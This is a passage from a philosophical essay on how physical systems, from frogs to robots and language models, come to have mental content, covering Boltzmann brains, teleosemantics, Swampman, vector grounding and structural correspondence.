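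Draper answers that the thermometer example leaves out whether the buyer already had good reason to trust her thermometer. If she did, an uninformative fact about its origin should not change her mind, and Draper holds that everybody starts with good reason to trust their faculties. He concedes that a definitely low probability that our faculties are reliable, given naturalism and evolution, would be a defeater. Fitelson and Sober disagree, because a naturalist may have other grounds for thinking our faculties reliable. They compare this to drawing the seven of diamonds from a standard pack, where the chance is one in 52 but the person who draws it has no reason to doubt the card or the pack. They add that a reason to doubt that the great bulk of our beliefs are true is not yet a reason to doubt that a good many are.

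The pill seems the closer comparison, because people can check their faculties only by using them, whereas the card player can look at the card again. But Plantinga's theist has the same difficulty, since she must trust her reasoning when she concludes that a truthful God designed it. Fitelson and Sober say that neither side can answer someone who doubts everything at once. The lack of an independent check therefore does not count against naturalism in particular. To show that naturalism is worse off, Plantinga needs his earlier claim that a material mind would probably be unreliable, and that claim depends on his view of content.

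### Observers made by chance

Some theories in physics predict that most minds with our experiences are unreliable. If a universe is large enough and lasts long enough, particles moving at random will occasionally form any given arrangement, including a human brain with apparent memories. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. Its memories, such as a memory of reading about astronomy, would be of events that never happened. According to some cosmological theories, including arguably the one that best fits current observations, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary ones.

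In *Lessons from the Void*, Saad identifies two philosophical assumptions that turn this prediction into a threat. The first is that physically identical brains have the same experiences, at least under the same laws of nature. The second, a principle of indifference, is that people should divide their confidence equally among all the observers they might be, given their experience. Together with the physics, these assumptions imply that the reader is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

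The physicist Sean Carroll calls theories of this kind "cognitively unstable". A person who accepts one because of astronomical data should conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain, and that her memories of the data are random. She then has no reason to accept the theory. If she goes back to trusting her memories, the data again give her reason to accept it. Carroll advises rejecting such theories because of this instability, even without evidence against them.

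Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, explains what goes wrong by distinguishing two kinds of evidence. Primary evidence supports a theory directly. Proximal evidence is our evidence for the primary evidence, largely records and testimony. For example, a measurement of the speed of distant galaxies is primary evidence for a cosmological theory, and a scientist's memory of reading the published result is proximal evidence. The theory may make that measurement very likely, but if it also implies that most apparent memories of the measurement arose by chance, it makes having such a memory no more likely than a rival theory would. Wallace concludes that the apparent evidence for self-undermining theories does not support them.

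*Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) attributes the problem to using evidence selectively. One tape can make a suspect look guilty even though two tapes together clear him. Similarly, the laws of physics and a person's present data suggest that she is a Boltzmann brain only if she ignores the rest of her evidence.

### Elga's pill bottle

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion and uses a simpler case to show why. Someone swallows a pill from a bottle she is fairly sure contains aspirin, then reads the label. It identifies the drug as Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the text on pill bottles. If she trusts her eyes, she must conclude that she has taken a drug that makes them untrustworthy. But if she then distrusts them, she seems to lose her only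 evidence that she took it.

Elga works out what she should believe using Bayes' theorem. Let L be the hypothesis that she took Labelscramble and E the experience of seeming to read that label. Then

P(L|E) = P(E|L)P(L) / [P(E|L)P(L) + P(E|not-L)P(not-L)].

To illustrate his results with invented figures, suppose that before looking she gave L a probability of 0.001, and that the drug makes one user in 10,000 see this particular label.

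If she was certain that only Labelscramble could make her misread a label, and that the bottle was correctly labelled, then P(E|not-L) is zero. The formula gives 0.0000001 / 0.0000001, which is 1. She should be sure that she took the drug, because only the drug could have given her this experience. That reason does not require her eyes to be working, so an unreliable faculty can happen to produce correct evidence of its own unreliability.

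More realistically, she might have considered 50 possible mishaps, including Labelscramble, another hallucinogen, a labelling error and failing eyesight. Suppose that each had the same initial probability of 0.001 and was equally likely to produce the experience, and that the experience would hardly ever occur if nothing were wrong. Each mishap would then have a probability of about 2%. She should therefore be nearly certain that something is wrong but doubt that it is Labelscramble.

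The answer changes again if Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, while a faulty labelling machine prints the name and description of one of 10,000 real drugs. With 27 possible characters, the chance that the drug would make her see any particular text is about 10⁻¹⁴³, while the chance that the machine would print any particular drug's description is 10⁻⁴. Reading a clear description of Labelscramble is then almost conclusive evidence that she did not take it. In all three cases the calculation gives a single answer, so she has no reason to keep changing her mind.

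Elga treats the Boltzmann brain in the same way. Someone who rejects the principle of indifference can believe that she is an ordinary human in a large universe, but someone who accepts it has to compare a small universe, in which she is human, with a large one, in which she is almost certainly a random fluctuation. Random fluctuations would probably have a far wider range of experiences than humans, so any one orderly experience would be much rarer among them. If her total evidence had a probability of 10⁻⁹ in the small universe and 10⁻³⁰ among fluctuations, it would favour the small universe by a factor of 10²¹. She should then conclude that the universe is small, even though her astronomical data seem to show that it is large.

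In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) also thinks that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to give these theories a low probability, and he finds it disturbing that Carroll relies on a separate principle to exclude them. Elga's conclusion is more limited. Philosophers disagree about how to update beliefs about who and where one is, and his model assumes one contested approach. He also allows that, under implausible assumptions, the evidence could leave someone confident that she is a Boltzmann brain. Even then her beliefs would be stable, because she would have a reason for them that did not depend on her being an ordinary human.

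### Why a reliable mind still needs explaining

Elga's method also suggests a different reading of Plantinga's argument. Biologists' memories of fossils and experiments are proximal evidence for evolution. If the contents of evolved brains bore no relation to their surroundings, such memories would be no more likely in a world where evolution had taken place than in one where it had not. The evidence for evolution therefore does not support a version of naturalism on which content is unrelated to the world, but it can support one on which the contents of memories depend on what caused them. Plantinga's argument gives naturalists a reason to reject the first version, but not to give up naturalism altogether.

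Someone who doubted all her faculties at once could not use this kind of reasoning, because she would have nothing to start the calculation from. The woman with the pill bottle can use it because she knew a good deal about drugs, labels and her own eyesight before she swallowed the pill, and she still trusts her ability to weigh probabilities.

A naturalist who trusts her faculties still has to explain why they work. The owner of a thermometer may be right to dismiss a rumour about the factory without knowing anything about thermometers. But an explanation of why the thermometer is reliable would mention that the liquid expands by a regular amount as it warms, and that the maker marked the scale against known temperatures. To explain the reliability of a brain or a neural network, the naturalist has to identify the physical facts that give a state its content, and then show why selection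 or training tends to produce states whose content is true. She has to do these in order, because nobody can check whether the robot's map is accurate without first knowing what it is a map of.

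## The view that causal history and function fix content

The simplest physical account of content is based on causes. When a fly passes a frog, certain cells in the frog's visual system fire and the frog shoots out its tongue. On the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes states of that type, so the firing represents flies.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that this theory leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose bees also set off the frog's detector. The firing then means "fly or bee", because both cause it, and a frog that snaps at a bee has represented it correctly. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* adds that the problem arises even when nobody has made a mistake. If a friend's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his childhood cat, the theory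 implies that Scott's thought is about cats or talk of dogs.

### Correlation without error

Perhaps the firing means whatever it correlates with best. The standard measure of correlation here is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a stimulus x and a detector state d it is

I(X;D) = Σ p(x,d) log₂ [p(x,d) / (p(x)p(d))],

where the sum runs over every combination of stimulus and state. The table gives invented firing rates for two detectors in the same pond.

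| What passes the frog | Share of all passes | Detector A fires | Detector B fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Bee | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Falling leaf | 50% | 10% | 90% |

Detector A carries 0.34 bits of information about whether a fly is passing, but 0.53 bits about whether a fly or a bee is passing. So if a detector represents whatever it correlates with best, detector A again represents "fly or bee".

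Detector B also carries 0.53 bits about whether an insect is passing. It could be a good leaf detector or an insect detector wired backwards and wrong nine times out of ten, and the formula gives the same number either way. Detector A's responses to leaves lower its score, but nothing in the calculation makes them mistakes. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the flies carry as much information about the detector as the detector does about the flies, although nobody thinks flies represent frogs' brains.

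To call a response a mistake, we need some fact about what the detector is supposed to do. Biologists talk this way about organs. A heart is supposed to pump blood, even if it is too diseased to do so. The most popular account explains this by history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise did not help animals survive, so making it is not a heart's function. Theories that explain content by functions of this kind are called teleosemantic.

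### What a state is supposed to indicate

Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, given the local background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is 1. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if it rings only when someone is there. If local conditions changed so that squirrels also rang doorbells, a ring would no longer indicate a visitor. A state therefore cannot indicate something false, but it can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so.

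In Dretske's theory, learning gives an internal state its function. Suppose an animal has an internal state that indicates food, and it gets a reward when it moves while in that state. Learning then connects the state to the movement because of what the state indicates. Dretske distinguishes the triggering cause of a later movement, which is the state itself, from the structuring cause, which explains why the state controls that movement. In the robot, a pattern of activation triggers a swerve. The pattern came to control swerving because, during training, it occurred when there was a table ahead. A fact about the past and the room thus helps explain a movement whose immediate causes are all inside the robot.

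Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske's theory cannot allow for both definite contents and realistic errors. If indication requires a perfect correlation during learning, learners never make mistakes while they learn, but they plainly do. If a weaker correlation is enough, a bird's internal state may indicate "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck" to different degrees, all of which correlate with reward.

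Dretske had noticed a related difficulty in bacteria that steer by tiny magnets. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to oxygen-rich water, where they die. This is an error if their magnets are supposed to indicate water without oxygen, but not if they are supposed to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske proposed that a creature represents the distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearby signals would cover every way it could do so. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list of signals a creature can use is eventually fixed.

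Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to history. A cow on a dark night may cause someone to think "horse", but only because horses cause that thought and the cow looks like one. Cows would stop causing the thought if horses did, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence, and held that the thought is about the cause on which the others depend.

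The test gives a less welcome answer for the frog, whose detector seems to represent small, dark, moving things rather than flies, because flies trigger it only by having those properties. It might even represent a pattern of light on the retina, since everything the frog sees affects the detector through such patterns. Fodor's theory also applies only to perceivers whose faculties are intact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems to bring back the idea of proper functioning.

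### Producers, consumers and learners

Ruth Millikan starts with what uses a representation. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the signal's producer and the others are its consumers. Inside a frog, the visual system is the producer and the system that controls the tongue is a consumer. To find a signal's content, Millikan considers past occasions when the consumer's response helped its kind survive, and asks what the signal had to correspond to for the response to help. Snapping fed frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the visual system's signal means that there is frog food there.

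On this theory, a signal need not be reliable, as long as it was right often enough to be worth using. Critics have objected that the theory makes contents too specific. The frog also needed its fly to be free of disease, so perhaps the frog's state means "uninfected food". Millikan has answered a similar objection about oxygen and gravity by saying that content includes only conditions that normally vary with the representation. That answer may work for infections too, since the frog's state does not vary with them.

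Paul Pietroski's invented creatures, the kimu, are a harder case. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. Those kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way", and she accepts this. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there.

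Karen Neander, who thought that the toad's cells represent "worm-like" things, avoids this result by holding that a representation's content is what its producer was selected for responding to. Natural selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestor had, and no kimu's visual system ever responded to the absence of snorf. It responded to red, so its state means red. Frogs' eyes never responded to nutrition, so the frog represents something small, dark and moving. It does not represent the light on its retina, because responding to the light was a means of responding to the object. On this view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no perceptual error, but a frog with damage to its thalamus, which may attack an experimenter's hand or its own legs, does make one.

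Nicholas Shea lets functions come from learning as well as from natural selection, because evolution did not design anyone's concept of a fridge, let alone a cleaning robot's map. On his account, a state represents a condition when the system uses the state's relation to that condition to produce results that evolution or feedback has stabilised. Even a short period of learning can begin to give a state content.

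One obstacle is that natural selection works by some variants leaving more copies than others, whereas a learning brain keeps some connections and loses others. Justin Garson argues that keeping some and discarding others is enough to count as selection. The definition has to be loosened in a similar way to include gradient descent, which adjusts a single network rather than choosing among many. Even so, the robot's wall pattern is in the network because patterns like it raised the score, and attributing a function requires this kind of explanation.

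### Where error correction is heading

Buckner proposes looking at the direction of learning instead of its history. He considers animals and networks that constantly predict their next inputs and revise themselves when the predictions fail. Suppose such an animal sees a plastic decoy and its "duck" state becomes active. From past experience, the animal expects quacking and feathers. When these do not appear, it has evidence of a mistake, and it may give more weight to quacking and less to shape. Over many such revisions, the state will come to track ducks better.

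Buckner defines a state's content as the property that the state is systematically likely to indicate better, in its environment, whenever properly functioning error-correction learning revises it. This property can differ from the features the state currently responds to, so the content of the "duck" state is ducks even while the state still responds to decoys.

To detect an error, the system only has to compare the sights and sounds it predicted with those that arrive. These simpler inputs already have more basic contents, which evolution or conditioning gave them. The definition isn't circular, because the system doesn't first have to identify what its state is about. Each comparison uses current predictions and current inputs, so the future doesn't act on the present.

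Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past responses suggest that her concept covered both. Buckner says she meant cats and was wrong, because correction would predictably lead her to tell the two apart. A frog that never stops snapping at pellets has no such concept of flies to misapply, although it may have content of the basic kind.

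The theory also helps to interpret experiments. Scientists have long disputed whether animals represent what others can see or only respond to the direction of their gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then to steal it. When the ravens later hid food themselves near an open peephole, while recorded raven sounds played behind it, they guarded the food as if another bird could see them. They had never hidden food near a peephole before, and there was no gaze to observe. An animal that applies the same internal state to new cues in this way is more plausibly tracking seeing than any fixed list of cues.

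Buckner's theory still depends partly on function, because it requires the learning to be "properly functioning". It also applies less clearly to a network whose weights engineers have frozen. If the robot can no longer revise its map after a collision, its states have forward-looking content only in the sense that further training would move them in some direction, and that direction might depend on the training.

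### Information, use and function

Most of these theories set three requirements for a vehicle to represent a feature. The vehicle must vary reliably with the feature, as smoke varies with fire (the *information condition*). Later processing must depend on the vehicle in a way suited to that feature (the *use condition*). Finally, the vehicle must have this role because of selection or learning. This last requirement, about function, makes error possible.

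The robot's processor might run slightly warmer in the sunny hall than in the bedroom. Its temperature would carry information about the robot's location, but it would not represent the hall if nothing in the robot read it. A jammed bumper switch still makes the robot back away as if from an obstacle, but it no longer varies with obstacles. The switch can misrepresent obstacles anyway, because it was reliable when training connected it to reversing. The information condition must therefore apply to the period when the vehicle acquired its function, since otherwise a broken sensor could never be wrong.

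Researchers can test both conditions in an artificial network with probes and interventions. Some theorists, including Shea, hold that structural correspondence can also help fix content.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

Fodor later argued that teleosemantics also faces the disjunction problem. If all the small dark things that moved past ancestral frogs were flies, then a detector of small dark things would have been exactly as useful to the frogs as a fly detector. Natural selection could not have favored one over the other, so the detector's function, and therefore its content, remains undetermined.

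The usual answer is that selection depends on causes. Hearts that pumped also thumped, but only pumping helped animals survive, so two properties that always occur together can still play different parts in the history. This rules out side effects, but it doesn't choose between steps in a single causal chain. Neander gives the example of a gene that changed the shape of antelopes' haemoglobin, which let them take up more oxygen and so climb to higher ground, eat better grass and resist disease. Each step contributed to the gene's success. In the same way, the frog's detector succeeded both by responding to small dark things and by getting the frog fed.

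Each theorist therefore has to say which link in the chain determines the content. Millikan chooses the benefit, and Neander chooses the cause to which the detector responds. David Papineau and Daniel Dennett think that there may be no single answer for an animal as simple as a frog, and that this is not a problem.

The choice between Neander's theory and Millikan's affects how often a system counts as right. In a pond where one small dark speck in five is inedible, a frog that snaps at every speck is right every time on Neander's theory and 80% of the time on Millikan's. The theories agree more often about the robot. Both count the box that appeared on its map because of a patch of sunlight as an error. On Millikan's theory, it is an error because there was nothing to bump into. On Neander's, it is an error because training had connected the pattern to reflections from solid surfaces and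 there was no such surface.

Fodor also argues that no history of selection could separate having three straight sides from having three angles, the same example Plantinga used against Dretske. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that these are one property thought about in two ways, or that the two concepts have different parts, one involving sides and the other angles. The second reply requires an account of how simple contents combine into complex ones, which teleosemantics does not provide by itself.

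### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp came together by chance to form an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman would walk into Davidson's house and talk about philosophy, and no friend would notice the difference. But his parts were not selected for any function, and he has never learned anything. If content depends on history, his brain states are about nothing. The same would be true of a Boltzmann brain.

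Many people find this incredible, especially if they think that physical duplicates have the same experiences. If so, Swampman would have the experience of seeing red, and it is hard to understand how something could seem red to him if none of his states had content. Dretske avoided the difficulty by denying that Swampman would have experiences.

Defenders of teleosemantics also question the intuition. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of the "fuel gauge" does not move with the level in the tank. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so it has not failed at anything, though people are tempted to call it broken. Millikan and Neander add that a theory of content is like the theory that water is H₂O. A different liquid that looked and tasted the same would not be water, even if people naturally called it that, and an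 imaginary Swampman likewise cannot refute a theory that explains actual minds.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept the same result for artificial networks. They imagine an untrained language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. It would write the same sentences, but on their view its internal states would not represent anything until further training gave them functions. The view still allows ordinary copies of a trained network to represent things. When a manufacturer loads the network into thousands of robots, each copy has its weights because the original worked, so it shares the original's history.

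On this view, an engineer could examine two identical chips, one trained and one accidental, and find nothing to show that only the trained one contained a map. This seems to make content irrelevant to behaviour, because the two robots would drive in the same way. Dretske's distinction between what a state causes and how it came to be wired to cause it helps with this problem. The trained robot's pattern controls its swerving because of tables the robot met in the past, whereas the accidental robot has the same connection by luck.

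Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, drops the requirement of an actual history. He holds that a thing's meaning is what it has been optimised to reflect, and he distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process, such as evolution or training, shaped it. It is structurally optimised if treating it as fitted to a purpose predicts its features well, whatever its origin. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense.

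Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas has probably formed the shape "1+1=2" for an instant. The shape means nothing if meaning requires historical optimisation, but it seems to be a true statement if structural optimisation is enough. One could object that random motion explains gas much better than purpose does, but Demski replies that purpose explains this patch at this moment very well. He concludes that people can choose either sense of optimisation, depending on which cases they want to include. Someone who chooses the historical sense can still allow that Swampman's thoughts soon acquire meaning, because his brain starts to improve them as he looks around.

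James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, suggests as a compromise that a state has content if it passes between a producer and a consumer with the right causal roles, whatever their past. Swampman has a producer and consumer of this kind, unlike the gas. Diacoumis concedes that without a history it may be unclear which consumer matters. Error is a further problem, because a system's structure looks less optimised for accuracy the worse its states fit the world. Structure is therefore the poorest guide to content in the cases a theory of misrepresentation most needs to explain, whereas a record of training does not have this weakness.

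### Text as a link to the world

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how anyone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more symbols. A language model seems to be in a similar position, since its training data are text and its internal states are vectors, or lists of numbers, that it computes from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They claim that some of a model's internal states can be about things other than words, but they do not claim that models understand language or have minds.

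The information condition is the easier one to meet. People write about uranium because of what other people found in mines and laboratories, so the text carries information about uranium, and the states of a network trained on it can carry that information too. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium either, yet they can think about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites experiments with probes as evidence that models' activations carry such information. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, is sceptical about the rest of the argument but agrees that a link through other people's words is no different in kind from the links people often rely on.

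Function is harder to establish, because a model succeeds at predicting the next token if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with fewer falsehoods. Training then changes the weights to make the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that carry information about the facts help the model produce such answers, and training keeps them for that reason. This gives them the function of tracking the facts, which they fail to perform when the model produces a false statement.

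Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a model has content, when earlier training produces most of what is impressive about these models. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content is unrelated to having impressive abilities, since simple animals have states with content and a complicated machine could do impressive things without any.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that training a network to predict text can be enough to make its internal representations about the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network of limited size can often predict better by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT. Researchers trained this small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and it came to encode the positions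 of the pieces. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect text prediction to be enough only in limited domains, because most text does not follow fixed rules as a game does.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the same theory but concludes that the states of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly objects that a model's history of selection depends on human raters for its connection with the world. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to find food and escape danger, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language.

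The dispute is another version of the problem about the frog. Raters' beliefs usually match the facts, so a state that tracks one will largely track the other, except when the raters are wrong. If most raters think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will reward the model for agreeing. The model loses nothing by agreeing, whereas a frog that swallows pellets goes hungry. Where raters judge by what they already believe, the conference paper therefore better explains what training selected. The same may hold for pretraining on ordinary text, because when a writer's beliefs differ from the facts, her beliefs better predict what she will write.

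But training does not always work through human opinion. If a model is scored on whether a program it wrote runs correctly, a faulty program fails no matter what anyone believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the robot's posture and action sequences. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the robot get a physical result. Having a camera or a body is not enough, since a network that only learns to match photographs with captions may represent no more than matching requires. The important question is whether success depended on the facts, and the answer can differ between states of a single model, so one state might track a bug in a program while another tracks what people like to hear about the Great Wall.

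### Words that inherit their reference

A model's words might refer to things even if its internal states represent nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. People today can refer to Shakespeare without having met him, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who had. A model's training text has a history of this kind, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough to connect the model's words to the world.

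Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), explain how this could happen without the model having any beliefs. If a page from a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. A program that picks single words at random from its training text copies words in a similar way, so its "Shakespeare" can also refer to him. But if it happens to produce the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence means nothing, because only chance put the words together.

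A slightly better program replaces the name in that sentence with another, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, so it must be meaningful. The difference is that the program reliably preserves the grammar of a sentence that a person wrote. But preserving grammar is not enough, because a grammatical string can be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a modern model's new sentences inherit meaning because the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, and reliably passes that intelligibility on.

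*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that inheritance is not enough, because words need suitable intentions behind them, models lack these intentions, and deferring to other speakers cannot replace them. Lederman and Mahowald raise a different difficulty, which is that a model can invent a name for something new, and no earlier use of the name could have given it that reference. This would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions. They note that on views like Dennett's, which ascribe beliefs wherever doing so explains behaviour well, such cases are evidence that it does.

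Inherited reference could make a model's sentences true or false, but it does not explain content in brains or robots. A photocopied page can refer to Shakespeare, but nothing in the photocopier represents him or depends on representing him accurately. The chain of uses must also begin with people whose thoughts were already about Shakespeare, and a naturalist still has to explain how those thoughts were about him.

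### Scoring history and function

| Requirement | Theories of past selection | Buckner's forward-looking theory |
|---|---|---|
| Content is physical | Yes, it depends on past causes and selection | Yes, given a physical account of proper functioning |
| Content can be wrong | Yes, when a state fails in its function | Yes, in systems that correct their own predictions |
| Content is relevant to behaviour | Yes, it explains why a state controls a movement | Yes, detected errors change later behaviour |
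| The process that produced content ties it to truth | Partly, since success required some accuracy | More closely, since learning improves accuracy over time |
| The account's believers have content | Yes for perception, unclear for abstract thought | Yes for concepts that experience can correct |

These theories handle the kidnapped robot well. In training, the marker's "kitchen" state helped the robot steer only when the robot was in the kitchen, so the state still means "kitchen" after the owner carries the robot to the bedroom.

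Abstract thought is the most serious remaining difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People can think about quarks and about tomorrow, but quarks are everywhere, so no ancestor gained an advantage by responding to them in particular, and nobody has ever responded to tomorrow. Millikan answers that evolution selected general learning mechanisms, whose products acquire new functions in new circumstances, much as an octopus's skin can match a seabed no octopus has seen before. Others hope to build abstract concepts out of simpler ones. An engineer who believes a theory of content needs one of these answers to work, because "content" is an abstract concept too.

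The history of success behind a signal such as a beaver's tail slap guarantees that the signal was sometimes true, but not that it was usually true. Suppose that a beaver loses one unit of feeding time when it dives unnecessarily, and that staying on the surface when a predator is near does it 100 times as much harm. Diving at every slap then benefits the beaver on balance as long as more than one slap in a hundred is a response to danger. The slap can therefore mean "danger" and be false 95% of the time.

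In other cases the theories make a state true too easily. The score that penalised collisions heavily seemed to produce a map on which every chair leg had twice its real width. But the robot succeeded in training because the map's pattern for a chair leg occurred when a leg three centimetres wide was ahead, so on Millikan's theory the pattern means "three-centimetre leg" and is correct, however far the robot swerves. To say that the map exaggerates chair legs, one has to compare that pattern with the map's other patterns, such as those for table legs and doorways, and check whether they share a scale.

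## The view that shared structure fixes content

Many philosophers think a map represents a flat because relations among parts of the map match relations among parts of the flat. Comparing these relations also shows where the map is wrong. A chair leg on the robot's map can be too wide only relative to the rest of the map. If an 80-centimetre doorway takes up 80 cells and a three-centimetre chair leg takes up six, the map exaggerates the leg's width, however well the pattern for chair legs has served the robot.

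They call this mirroring a structural correspondence. Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. V corresponds to H if there is a mapping f that assigns a thing to each vehicle so that, for any two vehicles v₁ and v₂,

V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

V and H can be quite different relations. For example, distance on the ground can correspond to distance on paper or to the strength of the connection between two brain cells. Some versions of the view require an isomorphism, which is a one-to-one mapping. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory now prefers a homomorphism, which lets two vehicles stand for the same thing, because he sees no reason to rule out duplicates.

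### A map of four cities

Suppose a network has an inner state for each of four cities, and each state consists of two activations: (0, 0) for Paris, (−1.8, 2.9) for London, (7.8, 4.1) for Berlin and (−4.8, −9.4) for Madrid. The distance between two states (a, b) and (c, d) is √[(a − c)² + (b − d)²]. For Paris and London, this is √(1.8² + 2.9²), or about 3.4.

| Pair | Distance between the states | Distance on the ground |
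|---|---|---|
| Paris–London | 3.4 | 340 km |
| Paris–Berlin | 8.8 | 880 km |
| Paris–Madrid | 10.6 | 1,050 km |
| London–Berlin | 9.7 | 930 km |
| London–Madrid | 12.7 | 1,260 km |
| Berlin–Madrid | 18.5 | 1,870 km |

At 100 kilometres to the unit, every distance is right to within about 4%. Accuracy therefore comes in degrees, and one can measure it.

If the first activation for Madrid is changed from −4.8 to 4.8, the distance to Paris stays the same, but the distance to Berlin falls from 18.5 to 13.8, which is almost 500 kilometres too short. The network then represents Madrid as being roughly where Sardinia is.

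Someone could object that the altered state accurately represents a place in Sardinia. Robert Cummins, one of the view's best-known defenders, answers by distinguishing a representation's content from its target, which is what the system is using it to represent. The state's position among the others fits Sardinia, but the network uses the state to answer questions about Madrid, and the error is this mismatch between content and target. This answer relies on more than structure, because the target depends on how the network uses the state.

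### Why use matters

Cummins illustrates the view with a toy car. As the car rolls forward, its back axle pulls a card past a pin. A slot in the card pushes the pin left or right, and the pin turns the wheels. If the bends in the slot match the bends in a track, the car gets through without touching the walls. The car has no sensors, so it follows the track only because the slot has the right shape. Slightly wrong bends would make the car scrape the walls, and badly wrong ones would get it stuck.

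The standard biological example is the rat's place cells. Their activity correlates with the rat's location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another. When the rat is resting, the cells can fire in sequences that trace routes it might take. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cites models in which the brain uses these links to find the shortest route to a goal. A correlation with the rat's present location could not explain how it plans a route through other places.

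Nicholas Shea counts a correspondence towards content only if the system exploits it. Later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the system's success. For example, vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Ranking the calls by how high above the ground each predator usually lives would produce a perfect correspondence with the heights, but it wouldn't count, because a monkey that hears a call doesn't compare it with the others. Artiga (2026) lists ten versions of the structural view and quotes Gualtiero Piccinini's remark that there is "an emerging consensus" in its favour within the study of cognition.

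### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that physics reveals only the structure of the world beyond our experience. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that, if this were true, scientists would know almost nothing about that world. *Structure, Knowledge, and Ostension* notes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap independently found the same problem in 1928.

A case with three elements is enough to prove Newman's point. Let l, p and m be the network's states for London, Paris and Madrid. Their second activations are 2.9, 0 and −9.4, in the same order as the cities from north to south. Written as a set of ordered pairs, the relation "has a larger second activation than" is

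V = {(l, p), (p, m), (l, m)}.

Now take any three objects, such as a teapot, a sock and a spoon. Assign the teapot to l, the sock to p and the spoon to m, and copy the pairs across:

H = {(teapot, sock), (sock, spoon), (teapot, spoon)}.

The relation V holds between two of the network's states exactly when the relation H holds between the objects assigned to them. The states related by V therefore have the same structure as the teapot, the sock and the spoon related by H.

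The proof used only the fact that there are three objects. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, and if any set of pairs counts as a relation, there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among them. These include every pattern that three states could have. The objects can be assigned to the states in six ways, each producing a different H, so the states can be matched to the objects in any order. The same construction works for any number of things. Newman concluded that saying some relation on the world has a given structure "expresses only a trivial property of the world", namely that it contains enough things.

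If any relation counts, the account of error also fails. The network that places Madrid in Sardinia is wrong about distance, but one can define another quantity that is 1,380 for Berlin and Madrid, 1,400 for London and Madrid, and so on. The faulty map is exactly right about that quantity. Since one can define such a quantity for any map with the right number of points, no such map could ever be wrong.

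### Putnam's permutation argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam later used a similar construction to argue about language. The true sentence "London is north of Madrid" stays true if "London" refers to Madrid, "Madrid" refers to London, and "is north of" holds between two cities exactly when the original relation would hold with London and Madrid swapped. If other predicates are reinterpreted in the same way, every other true sentence stays true too.

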